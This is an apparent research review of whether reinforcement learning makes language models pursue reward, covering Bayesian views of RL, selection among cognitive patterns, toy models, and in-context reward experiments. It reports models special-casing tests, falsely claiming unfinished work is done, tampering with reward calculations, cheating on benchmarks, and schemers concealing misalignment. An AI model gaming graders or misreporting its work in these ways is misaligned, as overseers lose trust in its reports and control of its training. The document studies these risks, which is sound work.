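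Route (c) may not require much new computation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a competent predictor probably has to plan already, because it can't model everything in the world and must choose what to focus on. If so, training could redirect that planning toward a new target. The paper also tentatively suggests that fine-tuning mostly targets capabilities the model already has. It leaves open whether the result is still a predictor conditioned in a particular way or has become something that prediction no longer describes well. Routes (a) and (b) fit the first description, and route (c) fits the second.

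### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

One common training method does have an exact description as conditioning. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the trained model moves away from the pretrained one, to stop it from drifting into strange text. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this objective is a reweighted version of the pretrained model. In the notation that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses when it restates the proof, with π for the pretrained model and s for a complete attempt, the best policy is

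π*(s) = (1/Z) · π(s) · exp(r(s)/β)

Here r(s) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, and the evidence is the assumption that the output is optimal, which is more probable when the reward is higher.

In the example, reweighting multiplies the odds of special-casing by exp(0.27/β), where 0.27 is the difference in expected reward. The rate rises from 7.7% to 9.8% with β = 1, to 54% with β = 0.1, and to 95% with β = 0.05. As the penalty shrinks, the "Bayesian update" approaches maximisation of reward. The claim that reinforcement learning only conditions a pretrained model is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because conditioning on optimality can produce behavior that the pretrained model rarely shows.

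The formula describes the best policy only on the training prompts. A special-casing rate of 54% could therefore still come from a trained habit, from greater weight on an author who aims for a high score, or from a changed rule for choosing actions.

### Training a network to predict the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a network trained only to predict can make good decisions if it is trained to predict the best action. Each training example for their network, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, came from a randomly drawn task and contained a record D of actions and the rewards they earned, a current state s, and the best action a* in that state. The actions in the record could be random or poor. The network learned to minimise −log M(a* | s, D), where M(a* | s, D) is the probability it gave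 to the best action. This is the ordinary language modelling loss, with the best action in place of the next token.

Whoever supplied the labels knew the task, but the network saw only the record. The best it can do is to average over the tasks τ that fit the record:

P(a* | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a* | s)

The last factor is the probability that the ideal policy for task τ takes that action. Suppose there are two slot machines, and the record makes it 70% probable that the left one pays better. The network should then give the left machine a probability of 70%. If it samples its choice from this prediction, it plays the right-hand machine 30% of the time. It adds each result to the record, and its predictions become more certain. In this method, called posterior sampling, the player draws one possible task from its current beliefs, acts as if that task were the real one, and repeats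 the process when more evidence comes in. Lee and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of their network does exactly this if it fits its training data perfectly.

Researchers already knew that posterior sampling learns efficiently, but it usually requires too much computation. The network approximates it in a single pass. Lee and colleagues trained such a network on records of up to 500 pulls from bandit problems with five machines, whose average payoffs lay between 0 and 1. On new bandit problems, it did about as well as two standard algorithms designed to explore, although nobody had trained it to explore.

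They also tested a 10-by-10 grid called Dark Room, where the agent earns a reward only at a hidden goal. On 20 goals absent from training, the network was given records of random play that averaged a total reward of 1.1, and it averaged 61.5. If the record included a pass through the goal, the network went straight there. When it had to explore on its own, it ended with higher rewards than a network trained by the *RL²* method.

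The network could also do better than the play it had learned from. In one experiment, a hidden linear rule related the payoffs of different machines, so pulling one machine gave information about the others. The records came from an algorithm that ignored this rule, but the trained network used it and did nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the relevant features in advance.

In the coding example, the best action is special-casing in the graded exercise and honest work in the other two situations. A network trained on best actions would therefore special-case 67% of the time, the same as a model that imitates a score-player who knows the situation. This earns 0.53 on average, compared with 0.62 for the maximiser. Sampling earns less immediate reward, but repeated attempts provide information about which situation is real.

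A base model differs from a Decision-Pretrained Transformer mainly in its training labels, which are what people actually wrote rather than what would have been best. If reinforcement learning makes a language model's outputs more like the best action in each context, it could lead the model to use the same kind of inference to make decisions. The labels need not be perfect, since Lee and colleagues got similar results in Dark Room with labels from agents that had themselves learned by reinforcement learning.

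But the Decision-Pretrained Transformer was trained from scratch, on tasks with explicit states, actions and rewards. The experiments didn't take a model that predicted ordinary text and change how it used its inferences. The results show that inference plus suitable training can produce reward-directed behavior, which is evidence that redirection is possible in principle. The paper leaves the implications for existing language models to future work.

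Two conditions in the theory also matter for language models. The first is that the test tasks must have appeared in training. Lee and colleagues bound the network's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an ideal player who knows the task. The bound grows with a factor C, the largest ratio of how often a task appears in testing to how often it appeared in training. If a test task never appeared in training, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, though the network may still do well, as it did on the new goals in Dark Room.

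The second condition is that the actions in the record depend only on what the player had observed so far, not on private knowledge of the task. Human text constantly violates this condition. A programmer who special-cases a test usually knows that the test belongs to an exercise, so the special case is evidence of an exercise. In the example, a model that reads a special case in its context should raise the probability of a graded exercise from 67% to 87%. But if the model wrote the special case itself, based only on a guess, it has learned nothing new about the situation. If it treats its own actions like other people's, it will still become more confident in the guess and more likely to act on it again.

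### Conditions for a general objective

A model trained by any of these routes could special-case tests and write about graders in its reasoning. To show that it has a general objective of obtaining reward, an experiment would have to establish four things:

1. The model estimates what earns reward from unfamiliar kinds of evidence.
2. Changing that estimate, and nothing else, changes its action.
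3. This holds in environments unlike those used in training.
4. It also holds where no text shows the rewarded behavior.

For the coding model, familiar evidence would be a test file or a mention of an autograder. Unfamiliar evidence might be an invoice showing that a client pays for every function that runs in under a second, regardless of its output. A model with a habit tied to test files would probably ignore the invoice.

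The second condition is easy to get wrong because most changes to a prompt alter several things at once, as the longer prompt in *ImpossibleBench* did. A proper test would keep the task and instructions fixed and change only the information about what the grader rewards. The prompt must also not ask the model to maximise its score, because then even a base model could pass by predicting how someone given that instruction would respond.

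Researchers could test the third condition by checking whether the beliefs a model trained on programming exercises has about the grader affect how it negotiates a price or summarises a medical record. A model could satisfy the first two conditions in code and fail this one. It would then be reward-seeking within programming, which is more flexible than a habit but much narrower than a general objective.

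The fourth condition bears on whether the model is only imitating an author who plays for the score. People have written about special-casing tests, flattering examiners and padding essays, so a model could reproduce these tricks from descriptions. Probably nobody has written about adding a line to a function so that the total number of lines is even. If the model works out from its scores that even totals earn a bonus and starts adding lines, it can't be copying a known trick, but it could still be working out what a score-playing character would do in a new situation. If it did this reliably everywhere, the distinction would matter little to a developer, because the model would pursue reward in the same situations as a model that wasn't imitating a character.

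Participants in the forum discussion also suggested that, instead of one fixed goal or a long list of habits, a network might have a process that produces a goal to suit its surroundings, such as winning in a chess game or passing the tests in a programming exercise. They could not agree on whether "winning" would then be the network's real goal or only a summary of the goals it produced. The second condition helps to settle this in particular cases. When a model knows that passing the tests no longer earns reward, it stops trying to pass them if it pursues reward, but carries on if it has merely inferred the usual goal for programming exercises.

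### What would count as new machinery

Training counts as building new machinery if it produces in-context learning ability that no prompting or small intervention can draw out of the base model.

The definition is about ability, not behavior. Suppose the trained model finds the even-lines rule after ten attempts, and its base model, given the same record of attempts and scores, never does. This gap alone doesn't show that the trained model has new machinery. The base model may treat the list of functions and scores as a log file whose next entry could be anything. It might do as well as the trained model if the prompt presented the list as a programmer's notes from trying to work out a hidden rule.

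If rewording the prompt doesn't help, researchers can make small changes inside the base model. They could add a fixed vector to its activations, or train a few special tokens while leaving the rest of the weights alone, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2. If one of these closes the gap, the ability was already there and reinforcement learning only made it easier to reach. What counts as small is partly a matter of judgement, but the intervention should be too limited to teach the skill by itself. Thousands of further training episodes, for example, could build the ability that the test is supposed to detect.

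A claim of new machinery can therefore never be fully proved, since someone may later find a prompt that works, and one such prompt is enough to refute the claim for the ability being tested. The claim becomes more credible as serious attempts to find one keep failing, especially if the gap grows with training and appears on arbitrary rules.

A model could acquire a new learning mechanism or a general objective without the other. It could pursue reward in every setting it meets using only its pretrained inference. It could also acquire a new, faster way of learning from scores but use it only on problems that resemble its training tasks.

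## Theory of when training favours pursuing reward over task-specific habits

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the source of the trash-collecting AI example, disputes the common belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, so a goal of obtaining reward would develop most easily from attempts in which the model was already acting to get it.

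Turner rejects two quick arguments for the opposite conclusion. One relies on theorems showing that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume much more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would inevitably end up taking it, even if the only supply were on the other side of the world.

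Turner rejects the other shortcut, the inference that the result of training must aim at reward because training selects for high reward. Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

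Turner attacks a strong claim about reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. A model could be reward-seeking without meeting this definition, since reward-seeking requires only that the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

In the essay, Turner also grants that when training covers a broad range of tasks, thoughts about reward might gain strength from every task, while each task-specific computation gains strength only from its own. He says he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. In a note added in 2025, he accepts that pretraining could make thoughts about reward available early in reinforcement learning, and says that whether training strengthens them is an empirical question.

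### Selection among patterns

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, published in December 2025, takes up the selection argument in a more careful form. It concerns cognitive patterns, which are recurring computations that affect what a model does, such as a motive or a rule of thumb. A pattern spreads if the actions it causes during training lead to its own selection. To find out which patterns do this, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph of what a model's actions can bring about. For the faulty prime test, one path through such a graph is

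special case for 7 → tests pass → high reward → update strengthens the pattern → pattern influences the deployed model → long-term consequences

A pattern could aim at any point on this path. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), in which Mallen develops the theory further, describes three families that all score about as well as possible in training:

- Fitness-seekers aim at having influence in deployment or at something shortly before it in the graph, such as reward.
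- Schemers aim at something further along. They seek influence because it would help them reach a long-term goal.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives aimed at earlier points, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user, which together produce high-scoring behavior.

All three would write the special case for 7, so the reward can't distinguish between them. The theory agrees with Turner on this point and adds other factors that might decide the outcome. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training can strengthen it in every environment, while each drive in a kludge is strengthened only where it is useful. Schemers also need an extra step of reasoning, roughly "score well, because that serves my long-term goal, and stop if it no longer does". Training never requires the last part, so the model might lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

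These are reasons to expect a general pattern to have an advantage, but we can't tell from them how large the advantage is. A narrow habit may be so easy to learn that it takes over before the general pattern can spread.

### A toy model of the competition

*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses this race in equations. It sorts attempts into those in which the model reasons about how to obtain reward and those in which it doesn't. In a single environment, the expected reward is

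R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

Here p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill s is the average reward of those attempts, and the local skill l is the average reward of the rest. The skill gap is s − l. A high local skill need not come from honest work. For example, a habit of special-casing awkward tests counts as local skill if the model does it without thinking about the grader.

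In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic derives a rule for the speed of each change. Each option has a score that determines how often the model picks it. An update changes the score in proportion to that frequency times the option's advantage, which is how much better the option does than the current average. The score of an option that the model almost never tries therefore grows slowly, however good the option is.

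The advantage of reward-seeking attempts is s − R, which equals (1 − p)(s − l). Multiplying by p gives the growth of the tendency to seek reward. For the skills, suppose each attempt either passes and earns 1 or fails and earns 0. Attempts that ignore the grader pass with probability l, and a pass beats their average by 1 − l. They make up 1 − p of all attempts, so their skill grows at (1 − p) · l(1 − l). The same reasoning applies to reward-seeking attempts, which gives three growth rates:

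- tendency to seek reward: αₚ · p(1 − p)(s − l)
- reward-seeking skill: αₛ · p · s(1 − s)
- local skill: αₗ · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The rates apply to log-odds, which for a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)). On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%. The constants α are learnabilities, which measure how quickly each quantity responds to the same amount of reinforcement.

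Reward-seeking can take over a single environment in two ways. It may start with a skill advantage that local skill doesn't quickly overcome. Or it may start with no advantage but gain one because a large αₛ makes it improve quickly.

#### An illustration

As an invented example, suppose one attempt in a thousand is reward-seeking at the start, such attempts earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.3, and all three learnabilities are 1. The tendency to seek reward then grows at 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.3, or about 0.0003, and local skill grows at 0.999 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21. Local skill grows about 700 times as fast, even though reward-seeking attempts earn twice as much.

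In the equations, the share of reward-seeking attempts has risen only from 0.1% to 0.10008% by the time local skill reaches 0.6 and closes the gap. After that, attempts that ignore the grader earn more, and the share starts to fall. With one environment, the model therefore ends up with a task-specific habit.

#### Transfer and critical diversity

Training on many environments changes this if what the model learns in one carries over to others. In the simplest case in *Physics of RL*, N environments have identical starting values, and a fraction c of each update transfers to every other environment. This transfer multiplies the effective learnability by 1 + c(N − 1).

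Suppose the tendency to seek reward transfers fully and neither skill transfers at all. With 700 environments, this tendency initially grows as fast as local skill but does not take over. The share of reward-seeking attempts climbs to about 0.24%, then falls once local skill overtakes the tendency. In this example, reward-seeking takes over only with about 1,200 environments.

*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking becomes common after training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed to make it dominant. In the illustration, the critical diversity is about 1,200 when reward-seeking starts at 0.1% of attempts and about 120 when it starts at 1%. This relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

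The result depends heavily on how much the tendency to seek reward and local skill each transfer between environments. If only a tenth of the tendency transfers, it takes about 7,000 environments for the initial rates to match. If local skill transfers as well as the tendency does, the number of environments cancels out and local skill keeps its 700-fold lead. Even if only 1% of local skill transfers while the tendency transfers fully, extra environments can speed up reward-seeking relative to local skill by a factor of at most 100, so the initial rates never match.

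Reward-seeking skill may transfer too. For example, knowing how to find out what a test suite checks is useful in many programming exercises. If reward-seeking skill transfers fully in the illustration, about 875 environments are enough for it to grow as fast as local skill at the start, so the gap lasts longer.

Because real environments differ from one another, *Physics of RL* also reports simulations with between 1 and 10,000 environments of varying difficulty, in which similar environments share more of what the model learns. Greater diversity again increased reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking improved scores on average and transferred no worse than local skills. Critical diversity again followed a roughly straight line when plotted against the initial share. The slopes of these lines are meaningful, but the absolute numbers of environments are not, because the paper rescales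 the distances between environments to make the simulations manageable.

### The starting point that pretraining provides

In the illustration, the number of environments needed to match the initial rates is 0.7/p, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader at the start of reinforcement learning. For an agent trained from scratch, p is practically zero, so no realistic number of different environments would help. If a pretrained model starts with p at 8%, nine environments are enough, compared with 700 at 0.1%.

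Pretraining probably affects the other quantities too. A model that has read a lot about exams and test suites makes better guesses about graders, which raises its reward-seeking skill. Its existing concept of a grader could also apply to both coding exercises and mathematics problems, so reinforcement in one would carry over to the other. But pretraining also teaches ordinary programming. If a model already solves 95% of its exercises without thinking about the grader, the gap in reward between reward-seeking and its ordinary habits is at most 0.05.

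If two patterns earn the same reward, the starting mix matters even more. Geodesic considers a model with one pattern that fails and two that succeed equally often in training, although only one of those two behaves well outside it. Whichever successful pattern is more common at the start increases its lead throughout training. Suppose that initially 9% of attempts succeed by trying to help the user, 1% succeed by trying to score well, and 90% fail. Under Geodesic's rule, by the time failures have dropped to 1%, the ratio between the two successful patterns has grown from 9:1 to about 240:1. The reward curve would look the same if the two starting shares were swapped.

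Real training estimates its updates from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same evenly balanced starting point often ended with different patterns dominant because of chance in the first few steps. The effect was larger with small batches and large updates. Two developers who follow the same training procedure could therefore get models with different motives.

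If one strategy consistently earns more reward than another, the model eventually adopts it, even if it rarely used that strategy at first. In another of Geodesic's examples, faithful work succeeds on 80% of tasks and an exploit succeeds on all of them. A model that starts with few exploits first learns to work faithfully, but switches to the exploit with enough further training. The long-run result therefore depends on whether task-specific habits can eventually earn as much reward as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* assumes that they can, so habits that start ahead may stay ahead indefinitely. But if some tasks can only be passed by working out what the grader wants, more training keeps pushing the model toward reward-seeking.

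### How well the assumptions hold

#### Sorting attempts into two kinds

A real chain of thought can mix the two kinds. A model might write an honest function, run the tests, notice that one contradicts the specification, and only then consider what the grader will reward. The update strengthens all of these steps together. *Physics of RL* lists this two-way classification among its unrealistic assumptions, along with using a single number for reward-seeking in each environment.

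The more serious problem is that the illustration treats every pattern other than reward-seeking as local. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments but isn't reward-seeking. Another guessed that the same is true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want. A general disposition to work out what the user intends and do it might spread by the same mechanism. In the illustration, this disposition would compete with reward-seeking because both would transfer widely, and it would have a large lead if it started at 20% of attempts. Diversity of environments therefore favours general patterns over narrow ones, but it favours reward-seeking over other general patterns only if reward-seeking scores higher.

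#### Independent skills

The equations treat the two skills as separate, so getting better at programming without thinking about the grader doesn't improve attempts that do consider the grader. This is implausible, since both kinds of attempt involve writing code. The post suggests letting local skill raise the reward of reward-seeking attempts, while skill at reward-seeking still wouldn't raise the reward of local attempts. Reward-seeking would then always keep some advantage and would take over more easily.

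Conversely, reward-seeking could produce a task-specific habit that replaces it. A model may first reason about the tests and discover that a special case for 7 earns full marks. The update strengthens both the reasoning and the code, so the model may come to write the special case without the reasoning.

#### Reasoning without a cost

Thinking about the grader takes tokens, and some developers penalise long answers. If the penalty for the extra reasoning lowers reward by 0.05, the reasoning stops increasing net reward once local skill comes within 0.05 of reward-seeking skill. *Physics of RL* explicitly ignores such penalties.

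A commenter who wanted the equations to account for resource use noted that it could favour either approach. Learning a separate skill for every environment takes a lot of resources, so one general procedure might reach the same score with fewer. But if reward-seeking depends on the local skill in each environment anyway, it requires extra resources, and training would do better to improve the local skill.

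#### Graders that the model can predict

The argument that training favours reward-seeking holds only if the model guesses correctly what earns reward. When the grader rewards exactly what the instructions ask for, working out what it rewards gains the model nothing. When the model guesses wrongly, reward-seeking attempts earn less than the others, so s − l is negative. Because the resulting decline in reward-seeking transfers between environments, training on a thousand environments with unpredictable graders would suppress it faster than training on one. Diverse environments promote reward-seeking only if s − l is positive on average.

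It is also unclear whether a model improves faster by reasoning about reward or by following narrower drives. Reasoning about reward might lead it to try better strategies and carry what it learns from one environment to the next. But a commenter otherwise sympathetic to the analysis thought it quite plausible that narrower drives improve more quickly because they direct attention to the most effective strategies. For example, a model with a drive to find bugs may get better at finding them than one that reasons about its score.

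One commenter questioned what the equations measure, using the example of a health app rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The app might seize control of the reward signal, force the user to exercise forever, or offer helpful encouragement. The commenter asked whether the post meant only to separate the first outcome from the other two. The author said no, and explained that the distinction was between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. On that definition, a reward-seeker could behave exactly as the app's designers hoped, so even if the equations show reward-seeking taking over, that does not imply any particular harm. The commenter then objected that the distinction conflates two separate properties, planning ahead and treating the reward process as something to manipulate.

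*Physics of RL* doesn't expect records of existing training runs to settle these questions, because too many things vary at once. It proposes experiments on language models in which researchers would first create a known skill gap and raise the starting share of reward-seeking by training on examples. They would then train on single environments to measure learnability and transfer, and on larger sets to check whether greater diversity lets reward-seeking take over from a smaller initial share. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect longer reinforcement learning to favor attention to the grader because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. They measured such a rise on some tasks during OpenAI's training of o3. The rise is in the direction the theory predicts, but a change over one training run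 doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

They also give a reason why more diverse training tasks may not solve the problem. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong cue by adding tasks on which that cue gives the wrong answer. For example, adding red objects that aren't the goal would soon break a habit of chasing red objects. But a model that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward also scores well on the added tasks, so training on them removes narrow habits without correcting the reward-seeking.

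### Aims close to reward

If a single general aim does emerge, it need not be reward. Redwood Research argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking apply equally well to several similar aims. Each is simple, applies in every environment and needs no long-term plan. The classic reward-seeker aims at the reward for the current episode, but a model could instead aim at the return on the current action or at influence over the deployed model.

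The return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms strengthen an action according to its return. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so without discounting every action has the same return, and the two aims lead to the same behavior. They come apart if individual actions also receive scores of their own. Suppose an overseer deducts a point from any command that looks risky and charges it only to that command, and the task requires one such command. A model that cares about the whole episode is indifferent to when it runs the command. A model that cares only about the current action does best to leave it to a later step, at every step.

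Redwood Research considers this narrower aim somewhat less dangerous, because a model has little opportunity to take control of anything in a single action. It also considers the aim less plausible if an action is a single token.

A model that seeks influence over deployment accepts a low score when a high one would get it replaced. This aim could arise directly in training, because the highest return doesn't always produce the largest update. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Beyond that limit, an enormous reward strengthens a gamble no more than a good reward would. Training would then favour a pattern that avoids the gamble, even though a model that maximises expected return would take it.

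Models with these two aims would also respond differently to what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own training process inside an isolated container. In theory, a model that cares only about the current episode would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew that the developers would then decline to release it, while a model that seeks influence would refuse. If developers respond to a failed test by training the model until it passes, they may replace a reward-seeker with something harder to detect.

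Redwood Research presents these as idealised cases and expects real motives to be mixed. Its later *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

These aims are hard to tell apart, as a dispute over one real model shows. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a version of o3, from before its safety training, that often went against the user's instructions to follow a hint about what earned reward. One commenter argued that only something close to a model that seeks reward on the episode would do this so openly, because a schemer, or a model that seeks influence in deployment, would avoid revealing its misalignment.

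The post's author replied that misbehavior on this scale rarely delays a release or leads to heavy retraining, so a model with a long-term goal might see little risk in it. Such a model could also come to rely on a simple rule of seeking reward, because the rule works so well in training that the model seldom needs to reason about its long-term goal. If long-term reasoning then disappeared from its chain of thought, that would not show that the goal had disappeared too.

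## Experiments that put rewards in the prompt without further training

Researchers can test what a model can already do with rewards by keeping its weights fixed, putting its past attempts and their scores in the prompt, and asking it to try again. If the scores lead it to do better, it has learned from reward within its context, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues' networks could also do this, but only after training designed to produce that ability. The experiments below used general-purpose language models.

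### Showing a model its earlier attempts and scores

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a language model a task, recorded its answer and attached a number labelled "Reward". The next prompt repeated the task and included as many earlier answers, with their rewards, as fit in the context. The model got no written feedback on its answers. In one version, they alternately instructed the model to give an answer unlike any earlier one and to give one that would earn a higher reward. In another, the model chose between these two instructions in each round.

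The experiments compared this method with three other ways of using repeated attempts. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best one. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer in words and then revises it. In Reflexion, the model receives its score, writes a reflection on what went wrong, and keeps the reflection for the next attempt.

The tasks included the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. ScienceWorld is a text-based game with 30 science experiments, in which the player earns points for completing steps. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for high-school students. The table gives results for the version with alternating instructions where the two versions differ.

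| Method | Game of 24, GPT-4.1 (% solved) | ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini (out of 100) | AIME, Qwen3-32B (% solved) | HMMT, Qwen3-32B (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 6 | – | 23 | 9 |
| Best-of-N | 49 | 75 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | 47 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Reflexion | 44 | 74 | 33 | 23 |
| Earlier attempts with rewards | 90 | 88 | 47 | 33 |

The most striking result is on Game of 24, where a problem counted as solved if any of 50 attempts was right, both for this method and for Best-of-N. If a single attempt had a 6% chance on every problem, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so there must be many problems that GPT-4.1 almost never solves when it starts afresh. It solved most of these too when the prompt included its earlier attempts and their rewards. When the model chose for itself whether to explore, it solved 84% of all the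 problems.

The mathematics results are weaker evidence. The rewards came from a separate model built to compare an answer with the correct one, so dozens of attempts with this feedback should beat a single attempt without it. The lead over Self-Refine on AIME also seems to be only one problem, since the scores are consistent with a set of 30 problems. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, Self-Refine scored slightly higher on AIME, 83% against 80%. With Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, the method only tied with Reflexion on both competitions.

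In a creative writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a sentence chosen at random. An automatic judge preferred passages written with rewards in context to those from Reflexion 59% of the time, Self-Refine 86%, and Best-of-N 94%. Over a further 50 rounds, coherence scores kept rising with rewards in context, while Self-Refine's scores levelled off and then fell.

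### Whether the numbers matter

A model could improve over many rounds simply because it sees its old answers and avoids repeating them. To test this, Song and colleagues ran versions with parts of the method removed or changed. Performance dropped when they set every reward to zero, and when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. Asking for a different answer each time without showing rewards did much worse than the full method, even when they counted the best answer so far. Always asking for a higher-scoring answer, with the rewards shown, did about as well as the full method.

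Setting every reward to zero removes information, but it also implies that every attempt failed, which might lead a model to abandon an answer that was nearly right. The version with no rewards at all doesn't have this problem, and it also did worse, so the rewards seem to contribute something beyond variety.

The instruction to earn higher rewards makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that follows it may just be doing what the user asked. Song and colleagues also tested a version without the instruction, but it was not among the best performers.

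They also looked at how Qwen3-32B processes the rewards. They took five attempts at each of 100 writing tasks and randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10, so the labels were unrelated to quality. They then measured how strongly the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, attended to each attempt. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention was significantly correlated with the label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to attempts labelled 10 and 348 to attempts labelled 1. So the network distinguishes high rewards from low ones, but a head could respond to the digits without affecting the next answer.

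None of the versions with altered rewards gave worse answers higher rewards. A model already has a good idea of what makes a passage coherent, so any encouragement to try again might lead it to apply that knowledge. But if the rewards favored incoherent passages and the passages became less coherent, knowledge of good writing couldn't explain the change.

### Scores that the model gives itself

In the Game of 24 and creative writing, GPT-4.1 produced its own rewards under a different prompt, so the rewards contained no information from outside the model. Song and colleagues explain the improvement with the common view that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

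In one of their sample prompts, the model had to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It added 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracted 13 to get 6, and then added 4 to get 10. The grader scored each step on whether 24 could still be reached, giving 3, 3 and 0. After the second step, the remaining numbers were 4 and 6, which make 24 when multiplied, so the rewards show that only the last step was wrong. With a single score for the whole attempt, the model would have had to find the mistake itself.

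These scores are a numerical form of self-criticism. Much of the gain probably comes from the extra computation spent checking each step, and a person could benefit similarly from marking their own work. But criticism alone doesn't explain the whole result, because Reflexion, which added written reflections to the same scores, solved only 44% of the problems. Song and colleagues suggest that written criticism often contains invented faults, which accumulate as the context grows.

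One experiment tested whether a model can learn something from rewards that it could not work out by itself. GPT-4.1 mini was given the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and had to reconstruct each abstract. Its reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With the rewards in its context, the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds and was still improving.

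This is the paper's best evidence that a model can extract new information from scores. The model may have discovered which words occur in the hidden abstract by seeing which versions scored higher. It may also have discovered something about the measure, since recall doesn't penalize extra words and a longer abstract has more chances to match. The second possibility is at least as interesting for the question of redirection, because the model would have inferred how its grader works. The comparison doesn't show how much each discovery contributed.

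In one ScienceWorld sample, however, GPT-4.1 mini scored lower on its next attempt because it tried to repeat a rewarded action in the wrong room. The task was to change the state of some water. The model first earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water there, and 2 for later turning on the stove in the kitchen. In the next attempt, it repeated the first two actions but tried to turn on the stove while still in the bathroom, and its total fell from 71 to 69.

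### Reflection and specification gaming

An experiment in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) came closer to rewarding worse answers. It studied specification gaming, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The five tasks came from earlier work by Denison and colleagues, who had trained models on a sequence of them and found that gaming spread from mild flattery to more serious deception. McKee-Reid and colleagues asked whether the same behavior could appear without such training.

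The experiments used four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. After each attempt, the model saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the model was prompted to reflect on how to do better and tried again with everything still in its context, until an attempt scored highly enough.

In the most closely studied task, the model had to report whether some required work was finished. The work was unfinished, but the model could earn a high reward only by falsely reporting that it was finished. In single attempts, GPT-4o mini never gave the false report in 10,240 trials, while GPT-4o gave it in 0.2% of trials and o1-mini in 1.1%. With reflection, GPT-4o mini gave it in 2% of its series of attempts, and the rate for the other models rose to as much as 97%.

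More tries alone would not produce such an increase. GPT-4o mini made no false reports in 10,240 trials, so we can be fairly confident that its true rate is below about 0.03%. Ten independent tries would then produce a false report at most about 0.3% of the time, well below 2%.

The result is more informative because the prompts described a grader that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, while the actual rewards penalised an honest report. A model that switched from the honest report to the false one was acting on the score despite the stated rule. This fits the idea that the model revised its estimate of what the grader rewarded.

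But the report had only two possible values. When one answer earns a low score and the prompt asks for improvement, the model can make the obvious switch to the other answer without a general theory of the grader. Its reasoning also wasn't always deceptive. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that it sometimes tried to finish the outstanding work, although the prompt had made clear that it was too late. The prompts also stated that the model was in reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to infer this.

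Reflection alone never succeeded on the most serious task, in which the model could earn a high reward only by interfering with the reward calculation. McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts from the reflection procedure. In two of three runs, the resulting model occasionally interfered with the reward calculation in a single attempt. Models trained on attempts made without reflection never did, but this comparison is weak because two of those three runs stopped early for lack of training examples.

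Later models needed less encouragement to game a specification. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments of 2025, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on most of one set of problems without being prompted to reflect on a low reward. They had also been trained with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, so the reports of failed tests in their context were one of several possible causes of the cheating.

### Failures of exploration

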